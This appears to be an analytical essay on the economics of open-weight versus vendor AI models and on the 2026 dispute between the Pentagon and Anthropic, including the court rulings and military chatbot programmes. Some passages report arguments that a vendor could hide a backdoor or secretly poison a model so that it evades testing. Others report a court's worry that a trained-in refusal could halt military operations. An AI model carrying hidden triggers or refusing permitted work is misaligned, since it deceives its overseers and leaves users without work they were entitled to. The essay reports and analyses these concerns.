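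Other measurements suggest a similar or longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months for long tasks, and reports that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

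The lag is often longer on tasks that a military or intelligence buyer cares about. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. This is consistent with the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the British and American government testing bodies found Kimi K3, an earlier model, significantly below the most recent frontier models. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind on the general index when it was released. On a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

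Public tests can also make the gap look smaller than it is. The American body, CAISI (2026), evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The developer's own choice of tests had suggested about two months. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, so the developer couldn't have trained on those. On a well-known public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, the scores were 44% and 78%. A US agency has some reason to prefer the conclusion that Chinese models are behind, but CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which makes the result hard to dismiss on that ground.

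Converting any of this into g requires a further assumption, such as that value is proportional to the share of tasks a model completes. Amazon (2026) published scores that allow a rough calculation, on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training data. Ergo scored 65.4, about 23% below the closed Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 85.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6, about 31% below Opus 5.5. The example's 0.25 falls between these two figures. Amazon has an interest in making Ergo look good, so a gap this large in its own test is fairly convincing. The real gap may be larger, because Opus 5.5 was not the strongest closed model available.

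Amazon's other results show how much g depends on the task. On one coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3, so there was no shortfall. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Kimi scored 35.7 and Ergo 21.3, against 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra.

For narrow tasks, g can be close to zero even with an old and fairly small model. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, built a chatbot to answer questions about Portuguese public services and compared it with the official one, which a large technology company supplies. Their chatbot used a 70-billion-parameter open model adapted to Portuguese and looked up the relevant government web pages before answering. On a scale from 0 to 5, it scored 4.14 on plainly worded questions, and the official one scored 4.02. On wordier questions, it scored 3.97 and the official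 one 4.01. One machine with ten GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) could serve 100 people at once, though some waited half a minute for a reply.

The Llama model that graded the answers in this comparison was also the one from which the researchers' chatbot was derived, so it may have favoured answers phrased in its own style. The chatbot also rejected 6% of legitimate questions as outside its subject. An in-house system can therefore have its own b, which here is three times the share that the vendor's restriction blocks in the worked example.

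How much a fixed lag matters therefore depends on what the buyer uses the model for. Being four months behind doesn't matter for a task that last year's model can already do well, but it may be unacceptable when a slightly better model would find a vulnerability before an adversary does. The buyers most likely to run into restrictions on cyber operations and intelligence analysis are often also the ones who lose the most by using a weaker model.

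### What building really costs

The best published guide to these choices is *Buy versus Build an LLM*, in which Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the options open to governments. Some of these researchers led the development of Singapore's SEA-LION models and Switzerland's Apertus, so they know the work first-hand and have little reason to discourage governments from building their own models. They still advise governments with limited money or expertise to adapt an existing open model, because training one from scratch is very expensive and requires scarce skills.

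The training costs they collect look small beside the 3,000 in the example. DeepSeek V3 cost $5.6 million to train, and Olmo 3.1, a smaller American model, cost about $2.75 million. But these figures cover only the final training run. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run, which would put DeepSeek V3 at roughly $7 million to $22 million. Salaries, data and buildings are extra. Apertus used about 6 million GPU hours on a public supercomputer that Switzerland had already built. At the $2 an hour that the other two figures imply, that would cost about $12 million. Hardware failures also add to the cost. Meta's engineers had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model.

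The 3,000 in the example covers a programme much more ambitious than a modest national model, one that would train several generations of large models over five years and pay for secure data centres and expensive staff. The figure could easily be several times too high for a modest model, but the conclusion would hold even if S were zero. Because the buyer's own model is 30% less valuable and costs three times as much to run, it would still yield only 700 − 300 = 400, about half of what the buyer gets by accepting the restriction.

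Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one. The 70-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION needed about 76,000 GPU hours, roughly one-eightieth of what Apertus needed for a model of the same size. A small version needed 1,350 hours, which would cost under $3,000 at the same rate. Most of the 250 in the example would therefore go on staff, security approval, and moving data and workflows. A buyer also pays much of this when it switches vendors, which is why the two one-time costs in the table are close.

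Falling costs alone would not make the open-weight model the best choice here. Even if it were free to install and run, it would be worth 750 to the buyer, less than the 780 from accepting the restriction. Open-weight models are also not always cheaper to run. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek cost anywhere from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the test.

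Five years is also a generous estimate of how long an AI system lasts. According to Lu and colleagues, commercial providers often replace their models within months to about a year. If the buyer had to pay the whole one-time cost again every two years, the net value of the open-weight model would fall from 620 to 545. In practice, some of the work would carry over.

Singapore's experience shows how the choice between building a model and adapting one can change with licence terms and model size. The country decided in late 2022 to develop language models, mainly to learn how to train them. When its team was building the first version of SEA-LION, the licence of Meta's first Llama model did not permit commercial use. The team wanted companies to be able to use its models, so it trained two small ones from scratch. The restriction gave the government-funded programme a further reason to train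 its own models, which it had already decided to do. Once models with more permissive licences appeared, and the leading models had become too large to imitate, the team switched to adapting other developers' models. For its fourth version, it chose a model with 27 billion parameters instead of 70 billion because users in the region found large models too expensive to run.

Lu and colleagues compare the options from seven perspectives, including sovereignty, security, cost and cultural fit, and leave each government to weigh them instead of reducing the decision to one number. Their framework is more complete than the formula, but two officials could use it and reach opposite conclusions without being able to say exactly where they disagree. With the formula, they would at least have to argue about a particular input. The framework is better at accounting for change over time, because Lu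 and colleagues recommend reconsidering the choice after events such as a change in a vendor's prices or policies, a major improvement in open models or a widening capability gap. In the formula, these events would change c, b, q or g.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the choices as exclusive, but a buyer can combine them. Suppose the buyer in the example keeps its vendor and runs a small open-weight model only for the forbidden uses. The buyer recovers three-quarters of the 20 that the restriction blocks, or 15. If the second model also serves as a backup that halves the loss from being cut off, it saves another 50. The combination is worth 845 before the cost of the second model, and it beats switching vendors if that cost is below 50 a year.

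This is the most plausible way a mild restriction could lead to an in-house model. It also makes the critics' claim more worrying in one respect, because the in-house model would handle the uses the vendor considered too dangerous. Lu and colleagues say that governments already mix commercial, open and national models, so this arrangement would not be unusual.

An early investment may also be worth making before it pays for itself. Small training projects give a government experience that it can't quickly buy later. Lu and colleagues argue that such projects cheaply preserve the option of building a model, and they also mention stronger bargaining power with foreign suppliers. A pilot project could thus be worthwhile even if it never replaced the vendor's model, as long as the vendor believed it might.

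The formula also assumes that an in-house model cannot be cut off. The buyer can keep running its copy, but the developer may stop releasing new versions, and g would then grow every month. An in-house system can also fail for other reasons. Lu and colleagues describe a legal chatbot that New York City built for more than $600,000 and shut down because its advice was unreliable.

The calculation also omits some benefits of leaving. A government may want a national model for prestige, or because it regards AI as basic infrastructure that foreigners shouldn't own. An intelligence agency may not want any company to know what it asks. These benefits are hard to price, but in the example they would have to be worth more than $175 million a year for an open-weight model to beat switching, and nearly $1 billion a year for training from scratch to do so. A big country might well pay $175 million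 a year for secrecy alone if hosting a vendor's model on its own machines would not provide enough of it.

Distrust of every vendor can have the same effect. The example assumes that the buyer fears its present vendor (a 20% yearly chance of being cut off) far more than the rival (3%). A foreign government that worries about the US government ordering all American companies to stop serving it has no reason to fear one more than the other. If it put the yearly chance of being cut off at more than 52% for both vendors, the open-weight model would become the best choice in the table, even with its 25% shortfall. If no vendor restricted anything, the threshold would be only slightly higher, at 56%. Both thresholds would halve if being cut off cost $1 billion instead of $500 million.

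## What the Pentagon did when Anthropic kept its restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and for more than a year Anthropic's restrictions caused no visible trouble. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in its August 2026 ruling, and neither side disputes most of it. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, one of several agreements of that size it made with AI companies. The terms that applied to the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout this period.

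The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon was preparing GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models, and wanted to include Claude. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December 4 to March 4, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged draft clauses by email, and the court found their tone consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it preferred one.

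On January 9, Pete Hegseth made the negotiating demand a general rule. His AI strategy gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". This probably made a compromise harder. Michael could no longer give Anthropic an exception in one obscure clause without contradicting the secretary's order and opening the way for every other vendor to ask for the same.

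Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

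Two days later, Amodei (2026) publicly refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it, though inconsistent threats can still be frightening.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

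Negotiations continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft with the comment "I think we are very close here", but they reached no agreement.

### Why neither side gave way

The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, elected officials and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and a company that adds its own prohibitions takes over part of that decision. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the administration, later defended the department on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying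 a critical system while reserving control over its lawful uses, because the military then can't be sure what it will be able to do.

Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but it seems to have made matters worse. The Pentagon took it to mean that an officer might have to call a company for permission in the middle of an operation, and Michael later described it as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". In hold-up theory's terms, the two sides were arguing over residual control rights, because Anthropic's proposal left the hard cases open and gave the company the right to decide them.

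The department also feared that Anthropic would interfere with the model itself. Michael warned in a four-page memo of March 2 that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during "ongoing warfighting operations". The memo became the official justification for the designation. In it, he called the model a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He added that the company had become hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, the episode he elsewhere called a "whoa moment". Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

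Anthropic defended its two exclusions on different grounds. On weapons, Amodei argued mainly that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, though he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" for national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but the department had not accepted. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law was inadequate. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If he is right, an "any lawful use" standard offers little protection against such surveillance.

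Better models could therefore make the restriction on weapons unnecessary, but the restriction on surveillance would still be needed unless the law changed. If the Pentagon had been willing to wait, Anthropic might have lifted the weapons restriction without a dispute.

Amodei also wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two exclusions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its model, so it knew only what officials had told it. Still, the government seems to have given the court no example of a mission that either exclusion had blocked, and according to the evidence, its agencies had praised Claude's performance. The department objected to what might happen later. In the previous section's formula, the share of value that the restrictions blocked was close to zero, and the chance of being cut off accounted for nearly all of the result.

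An early analysis by outside lawyers in Lawfare found that Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability, but that the designation went beyond what the statute allows.

### From one vendor to several

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In an interview reported on March 17 in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products that US forces were then using in operations in Iran.

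In this interview, Stanley said that the department was pursuing "multiple LLMs" (large language models) for "government-owned environments", and that efforts were under way to install a different model. He almost certainly meant that the department would host vendors' models on government networks. Some outlets reported his remarks as a plan for the Pentagon to build its own models. Bloomberg may have encouraged that reading by writing in its opening sentence that the department was "working to develop alternatives".

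The department's next step fits this reading. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that on May 1 the department signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. The agreement with Reflection could eventually lead to an in-house model, if the department downloads the parameters and alters them. But the department would have had little reason to sign up seven suppliers first if it intended to train its own model for this work.

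The department also added vendors to GenAI.mil, though more slowly. The platform launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had more than 1.3 million users by May. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. An official told her that the department wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a vendor that is too costly to leave.

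However, officials had already said at the launch that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would all follow Gemini. The dispute kept Claude off the platform, but the Pentagon had planned to add ChatGPT and Grok before the talks broke down, so their arrival wasn't a response to Anthropic's restrictions.

The classified systems were harder to move to other models. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on them had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported that he also said work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which commanders use to find and choose targets, had moved "months ago". If his estimate was right, the department missed its own 180-day deadline by a few weeks at most. That was fairly quick, given that the military was using Anthropic's models in a war while replacing them.

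Michael also said that the change had "been great". He reported that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. But Michael had run the negotiations, written the memo against Anthropic and overseen the replacement. The appeals court was also still considering the case when he spoke, so he would probably have praised the change however it had gone.

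### Where Claude remained

Toh and Mullins (2026) were more skeptical. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, they wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, citing reports of trouble removing Claude from critical systems. Fortune and Reuters had published those reports in March, only weeks after the ban, so they are good evidence that leaving was difficult at first but don't reveal much about the situation in September. Nobody outside the government has checked the 90% figure. It also isn't clear what Michael was counting, so the last 10% could be a few minor tools or the systems that were hardest to convert.

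A government official complained to Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform, which offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an email inbox, so adding Claude to GenAI.mil would not have solved the problem. The official didn't compare Claude with the models that had replaced it.

The clearest exception to the ban is in cybersecurity. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and gave some government partners access to it for defensive work. The district court cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it. The agency was reportedly doing so less than two months after the secretary had declared Anthropic a risk to national security. The reports don't show how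 widely the NSA used the model, but the government gave the court no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered so dangerous. Martin reports that when Michael was asked about Mythos in May, he said that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk and called the model "a separate national security moment".

This roughly fits the formula. The Pentagon replaced Claude where several rivals could do similar work, and the government seems to have made an exception where no substitute was good enough.

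### Two rulings on a vendor's power after delivery

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other. Judge Rita Lin had written in March, in the ruling reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that everyone agreed the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The courts had to decide whether the government could go further and label the company a danger.

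Lin's final ruling, on August 27, contains the fullest public account of how much control Anthropic had over its models once the military had them. After Anthropic delivered a model to the department or one of its main contractors, it could not access, alter or shut down the model, or read what users typed. A delivered model also doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a whole new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the department then test the new model before approving it for operations, without Anthropic's supervision.

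The government's argument changed as these facts came out. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model, and that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

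A vendor could in principle do this, because training can hide a behaviour that tests fail to trigger, and the buyer can't read a model's parameters to find out what it will do. But Lin found that many technology vendors could slip something unwanted into an update, and that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Only the department's lack of trust set Anthropic apart. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert attacks, not at a company that argues openly about its contract terms. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism.

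The poisoning argument also undermines the idea that the restrictions were the problem. The government's lawyers said the risk existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin concluded from this that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have spared Anthropic the designation, although Hegseth's ultimatum had implied that it would. If anything, a company that resents a contract it was forced to sign is more likely to sabotage its product than one that got the terms it wanted.

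In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25, by two votes to one. The case concerned the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The result was unsurprising because the same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI in wartime. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation.

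Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for regarding the continued integration of Claude as a risk that the Act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A Reuters report in Federal Times also quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

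Katsas's worry is compatible with Lin's facts, because a trained-in refusal can stop a task without anyone at the company touching the model. This is a better argument than the one about a remote shutdown, but the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about two contract clauses that had no technical effect on Claude Gov, not about refusals. The worry also applies to the replacement models. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused about twice as many of the questions that Army veterans wrote for EdgeRunner AI's researchers as Claude 4.5 Opus did. The versions that the military uses may well refuse less, but so did Claude Gov.

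The majority's ruling also depended heavily on who gets to judge the risk. The majority held that weighing the dangers of a new technology was part of the secretary's job and that he had not exceeded "any limits on his authority". A court can hold this without believing that Claude was likely to fail in battle, so the ruling is weak evidence about how much power a vendor keeps. Lin's findings, which the government mostly did not contest, are much stronger evidence.

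Neither decision leaves Hegseth's original order intact. The government conceded that he had no statutory basis for barring contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Its lawyers had already narrowed the designation in the California case. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an account on the law firm Wiley's website, the lawyers said it would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude for other customers, or even as a tool to write software for a national security system, though the department could forbid the latter separately.

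The exclusion under the 2018 Act still stands. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

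### How the theory did

Hold-up theory suggested that a buyer worried about one supplier of a general-purpose product would look for a second supplier before making the product itself. The Pentagon's response fit this prediction, as it found several other suppliers. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic".

Something similar had happened in 2018, when Google withdrew from Project Maven, the military's effort to find targets with AI, after thousands of Google employees protested. Toh and Mullins recount that Palantir soon took over the contract. Palantir now owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. Google chose to leave, so the cases aren't identical, but both times the Pentagon replaced an unwilling supplier with a willing one. After Google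 left, the Pentagon also became dependent on Palantir.

The delays also fit the theory that a model is hard to leave mostly because of the work done around it. Agencies that had built little around Claude dropped it almost at once. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Claude on its shared AI service on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into classified systems, needed more than six months. But the delays may also just reflect how heavily each agency used Claude, since a rarely used program is easier to remove.

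Nobody has published what the switch cost the Pentagon. Contractors bore some of the cost, including some that had no part in the dispute. Trade associations told the district court about terminated contracts and disrupted workflows, and said members had to re-engineer products they sell to the department. One Anthropic partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency, to a competing model. The associations supported Anthropic and had reason to emphasise the damage, but the government didn't dispute that contractors had begun reviewing their reliance on Claude. A buyer that can pass part of the cost to its suppliers will switch more readily than the formula predicts, because the buyer counts only its own share.

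The theory predicted the bargaining less well. In Grossman and Hart's model, two parties that both gain from a deal will make it. The Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic wanted to keep the military as a customer, and they disagreed about only two uses. The government also made refusing expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million it could have earned from the agreement. Anthropic still refused, perhaps for reasons of conscience, as it said. It may also have expected the courts to block most of the punishment, as Lin did, or believed that giving in would do more harm to its relations with employees and other customers.

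Fear of being cut off doesn't explain the replacement very well either. The Pentagon left Anthropic, which could not reach its model after delivery, and turned to vendors including OpenAI, which says it runs its own safety stack and deploys only through the cloud. OpenAI therefore seems to have more power to interfere during an operation than Anthropic had. The best defence of the Pentagon's choice is that interference by one vendor does less harm when others can take over, but the Pentagon could have had that protection with Claude among several models, as it had planned for GenAI.mil.

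Politics may explain some of this. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". The two courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated, so the motive remains in dispute. The Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI that OpenAI says rules out mass domestic surveillance. If the administration mainly wanted to punish a critic, a vendor with the same two restrictions and a less outspoken chief executive might have kept its contract. The episode would then be evidence of how this administration treats companies that defy it in public, but would show very little about how buyers in general respond to restrictions.

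The case was also unusual because rival vendors were willing to supply the Pentagon on the day it broke with Anthropic. A buyer facing the same restriction from every leading vendor would not have that option. The case is also famous because the talks failed. Agencies and vendors rarely have a reason to publicise the disagreements over terms that they settle, so failed talks are overrepresented among well-known disputes.

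Nine months is also too short to establish that the Pentagon won't build its own model. In March, during a war, it needed a model that would work in classified systems within weeks, and only an existing one could. Training a competitive model and getting it approved for secret networks could easily take years, so if the dispute did persuade someone in the department to start, the results might not be visible yet.

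## Military models and software kept in government hands

Armed forces were building their own chatbots and intelligence software well before the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, and several of these programmes have run long enough for their outcomes to be known. They offer a test of the second link in the critics' argument, that a buyer who feels vulnerable to a vendor ends up with an in-house model. Each programme's purpose matters as much as its outcome, because a model that an army built for unrelated reasons is no evidence that restrictions push buyers in-house.

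### Two chatbots for the US military

In June 2024 the US Air Force launched NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet. Commercial chatbots were spreading quickly, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, leaders wanted to give troops an approved tool so that they wouldn't put sensitive data into unapproved ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed NIPRGPT, called it a "bridge" to use while larger commercial tools went through the military's security reviews. The government's own slow approval process therefore prompted the project, and the laboratory expected better commercial tools to follow.

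More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried NIPRGPT within three months, and about 700,000 people across the Pentagon eventually used it. According to the launch announcement, units and users would pay nothing extra, but that does not show how much the Air Force spent.

NIPRGPT was an in-house model only in a loose sense. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, a spokesperson describes it as a set of commercial tools that industry integrated in coordination with the laboratory. The Air Force never disclosed the underlying models, but they reportedly included customised versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. If so, the Air Force ran the website, the accounts and the logs, while vendors made the models. According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), the system logged and audited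 every exchange, a certified military team had attacked it to look for weaknesses, and the rules barred users from entering classified or personal information.

In April 2025, the Army decided to block NIPRGPT from its networks. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, says in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) that NIPRGPT's security wasn't good enough for personal information and sensitive contract data. The rules forbade entering personal information, but users could still paste it in. Garciga argued that banks and drug manufacturers have similar data concerns, so companies had already developed the protections and the government didn't need to pay for them again.

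He was also promoting a rival product. In May the Army opened a workspace "powered by Ask Sage", a commercial system that offers many companies' models, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's AI office soon gave Ask Sage another $10 million to extend the workspace to joint commands.

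The Air Force's NIPRGPT closed on December 31, 2025, months earlier than planned and three weeks after the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial models. DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force gave users no tool for exporting their data and that they would lose access to their chat histories. Users can evidently lose access to a government's own system too, and with far less warning than the six months that President Trump allowed for leaving Claude.

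Dario Amodei and Emil Michael began exchanging draft contract clauses that same month, so the Pentagon was already arguing with a vendor about restrictions when it let NIPRGPT, its best-known homemade chatbot, close. That timing is awkward for the critics, but if NIPRGPT depended on vendors' models, keeping it would not have given the Pentagon much protection.

The Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT, is closer to an in-house model. Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, an article for the Army's acquisition magazine, dates its development to fall 2023 and its first deployment to spring 2024. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users. Three service members and five contractors ran it. They hosted models that Meta, Google and Mistral had published, and did not train any themselves. The Army can alter these models because it holds their parameters, though this team had not done so. The chatbot could handle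 both classified and unclassified information. Comanse explains that the Army wanted to protect sensitive information and have a chatbot that knew about the Army.

The Army moved CamoGPT back to research and development when the Ask Sage workspace arrived. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the tool had "gained traction in the absence of an enterprise AI platform solution". CamoGPT still had thousands of daily users in January 2026, and the Army planned to keep it for testing AI agents.

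CamoGPT's developers also wanted a language model made specifically for the Army. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the team, told Comanse that it would be much better at recognising Army acronyms and giving advice based on Army doctrine. The article appeared in August 2025, shortly before the dispute with Anthropic began, so Army engineers already wanted such a model for a reason unrelated to a vendor's restrictions.

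Other in-house tools are disappearing. The Marine Corps is moving from its older tools to GenAI.mil. The CDAO, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, is retiring GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and putting its data into GenAI.mil, starting with a Google product. The Coast Guard also uses GenAI.mil but continues to improve its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton.

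### DCGS-A and Palantir's lawsuit

The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), an earlier Army programme that cost far more than a chatbot, collects intelligence from many sources and displays it for analysts and commanders. *Distributed Common Ground System*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), lists an Army engineering directorate in Maryland as the lead integrator and Northrop Grumman as a major contractor. The Army was trying to combine 16 applications into one network.

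In 2012 the testers judged the software not effective, not suitable and not survivable. Defense One's *Distributed common ground system comes under fire* (2012) reported that the Army had already spent more than $2.3 billion on it. The Army then fixed critical security faults and removed the part that handled top-secret material. The testers rated the reduced version at least as good as the existing systems, and the Pentagon approved it for full deployment that December.

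The Army turned to custom software because it believed that no commercial product met its needs, not because of any vendor's restrictions. It still believed this when it planned the next version, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit recounts in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). Two studies, from July 2014 and July 2015, favoured a mixture of commercial software and custom additions. But on July 13, 2015, the Army's market research report concluded that the development effort "cannot be procured as a commercial product". The report listed three functions as commercially unavailable, without explaining how it had reached this conclusion.

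Palantir, which had been marketing a data platform called Gotham since 2009, asked whether the Army would buy a platform or "attempt to build one itself." The Army planned to hire one contractor to develop it. Companies write much "government-built" software this way, to the government's specifications and for a single customer. The government may own the software but still depend on the people who wrote it.

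Palantir first complained to the Government Accountability Office, which rejected the protest in May 2016 because the Army "had a reasonable basis for its acquisition approach". Palantir then sued. The Court of Federal Claims barred the Army from awarding the contract, and the appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2018.

Both courts decided the case under a 1994 law that requires agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable, so neither had to decide whether Gotham was the better system. An agency must determine whether a commercial product would meet its needs as is, after modification, or if the agency changed its requirements to a reasonable extent. The Army had been told repeatedly that such products might exist and had dismissed them with hardly any explanation.

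The Army had changed course before the appeals court ruled. In March 2018 it chose Palantir and Raytheon for a ten-year contract worth $876 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peter Thiel’s Palantir wins $876-million U.S. Army contract for battlefield software* (2018). The two companies let soldiers try their software and revised it in response. A year later the Army picked Palantir to deploy the system, according to the newspaper's *Palantir wins bid to build Army intelligence system* (2019). Senator John McCain had welcomed the new approach, saying that the Army had spent $3 billion on development. His figure and the contract's value cover different work over different periods, so they don't show how much the Army saved.

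The programme still had problems after it turned to commercial software. Palantir and BAE Systems won a seven-year, $823 million contract that let them compete for orders in the next phase, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir, BAE Share $823M Contract Award with Army*. In a later report on that phase, DOT&E wrote that the Army's test was inadequate to measure performance and that the Army had made the software available without formally fielding it.

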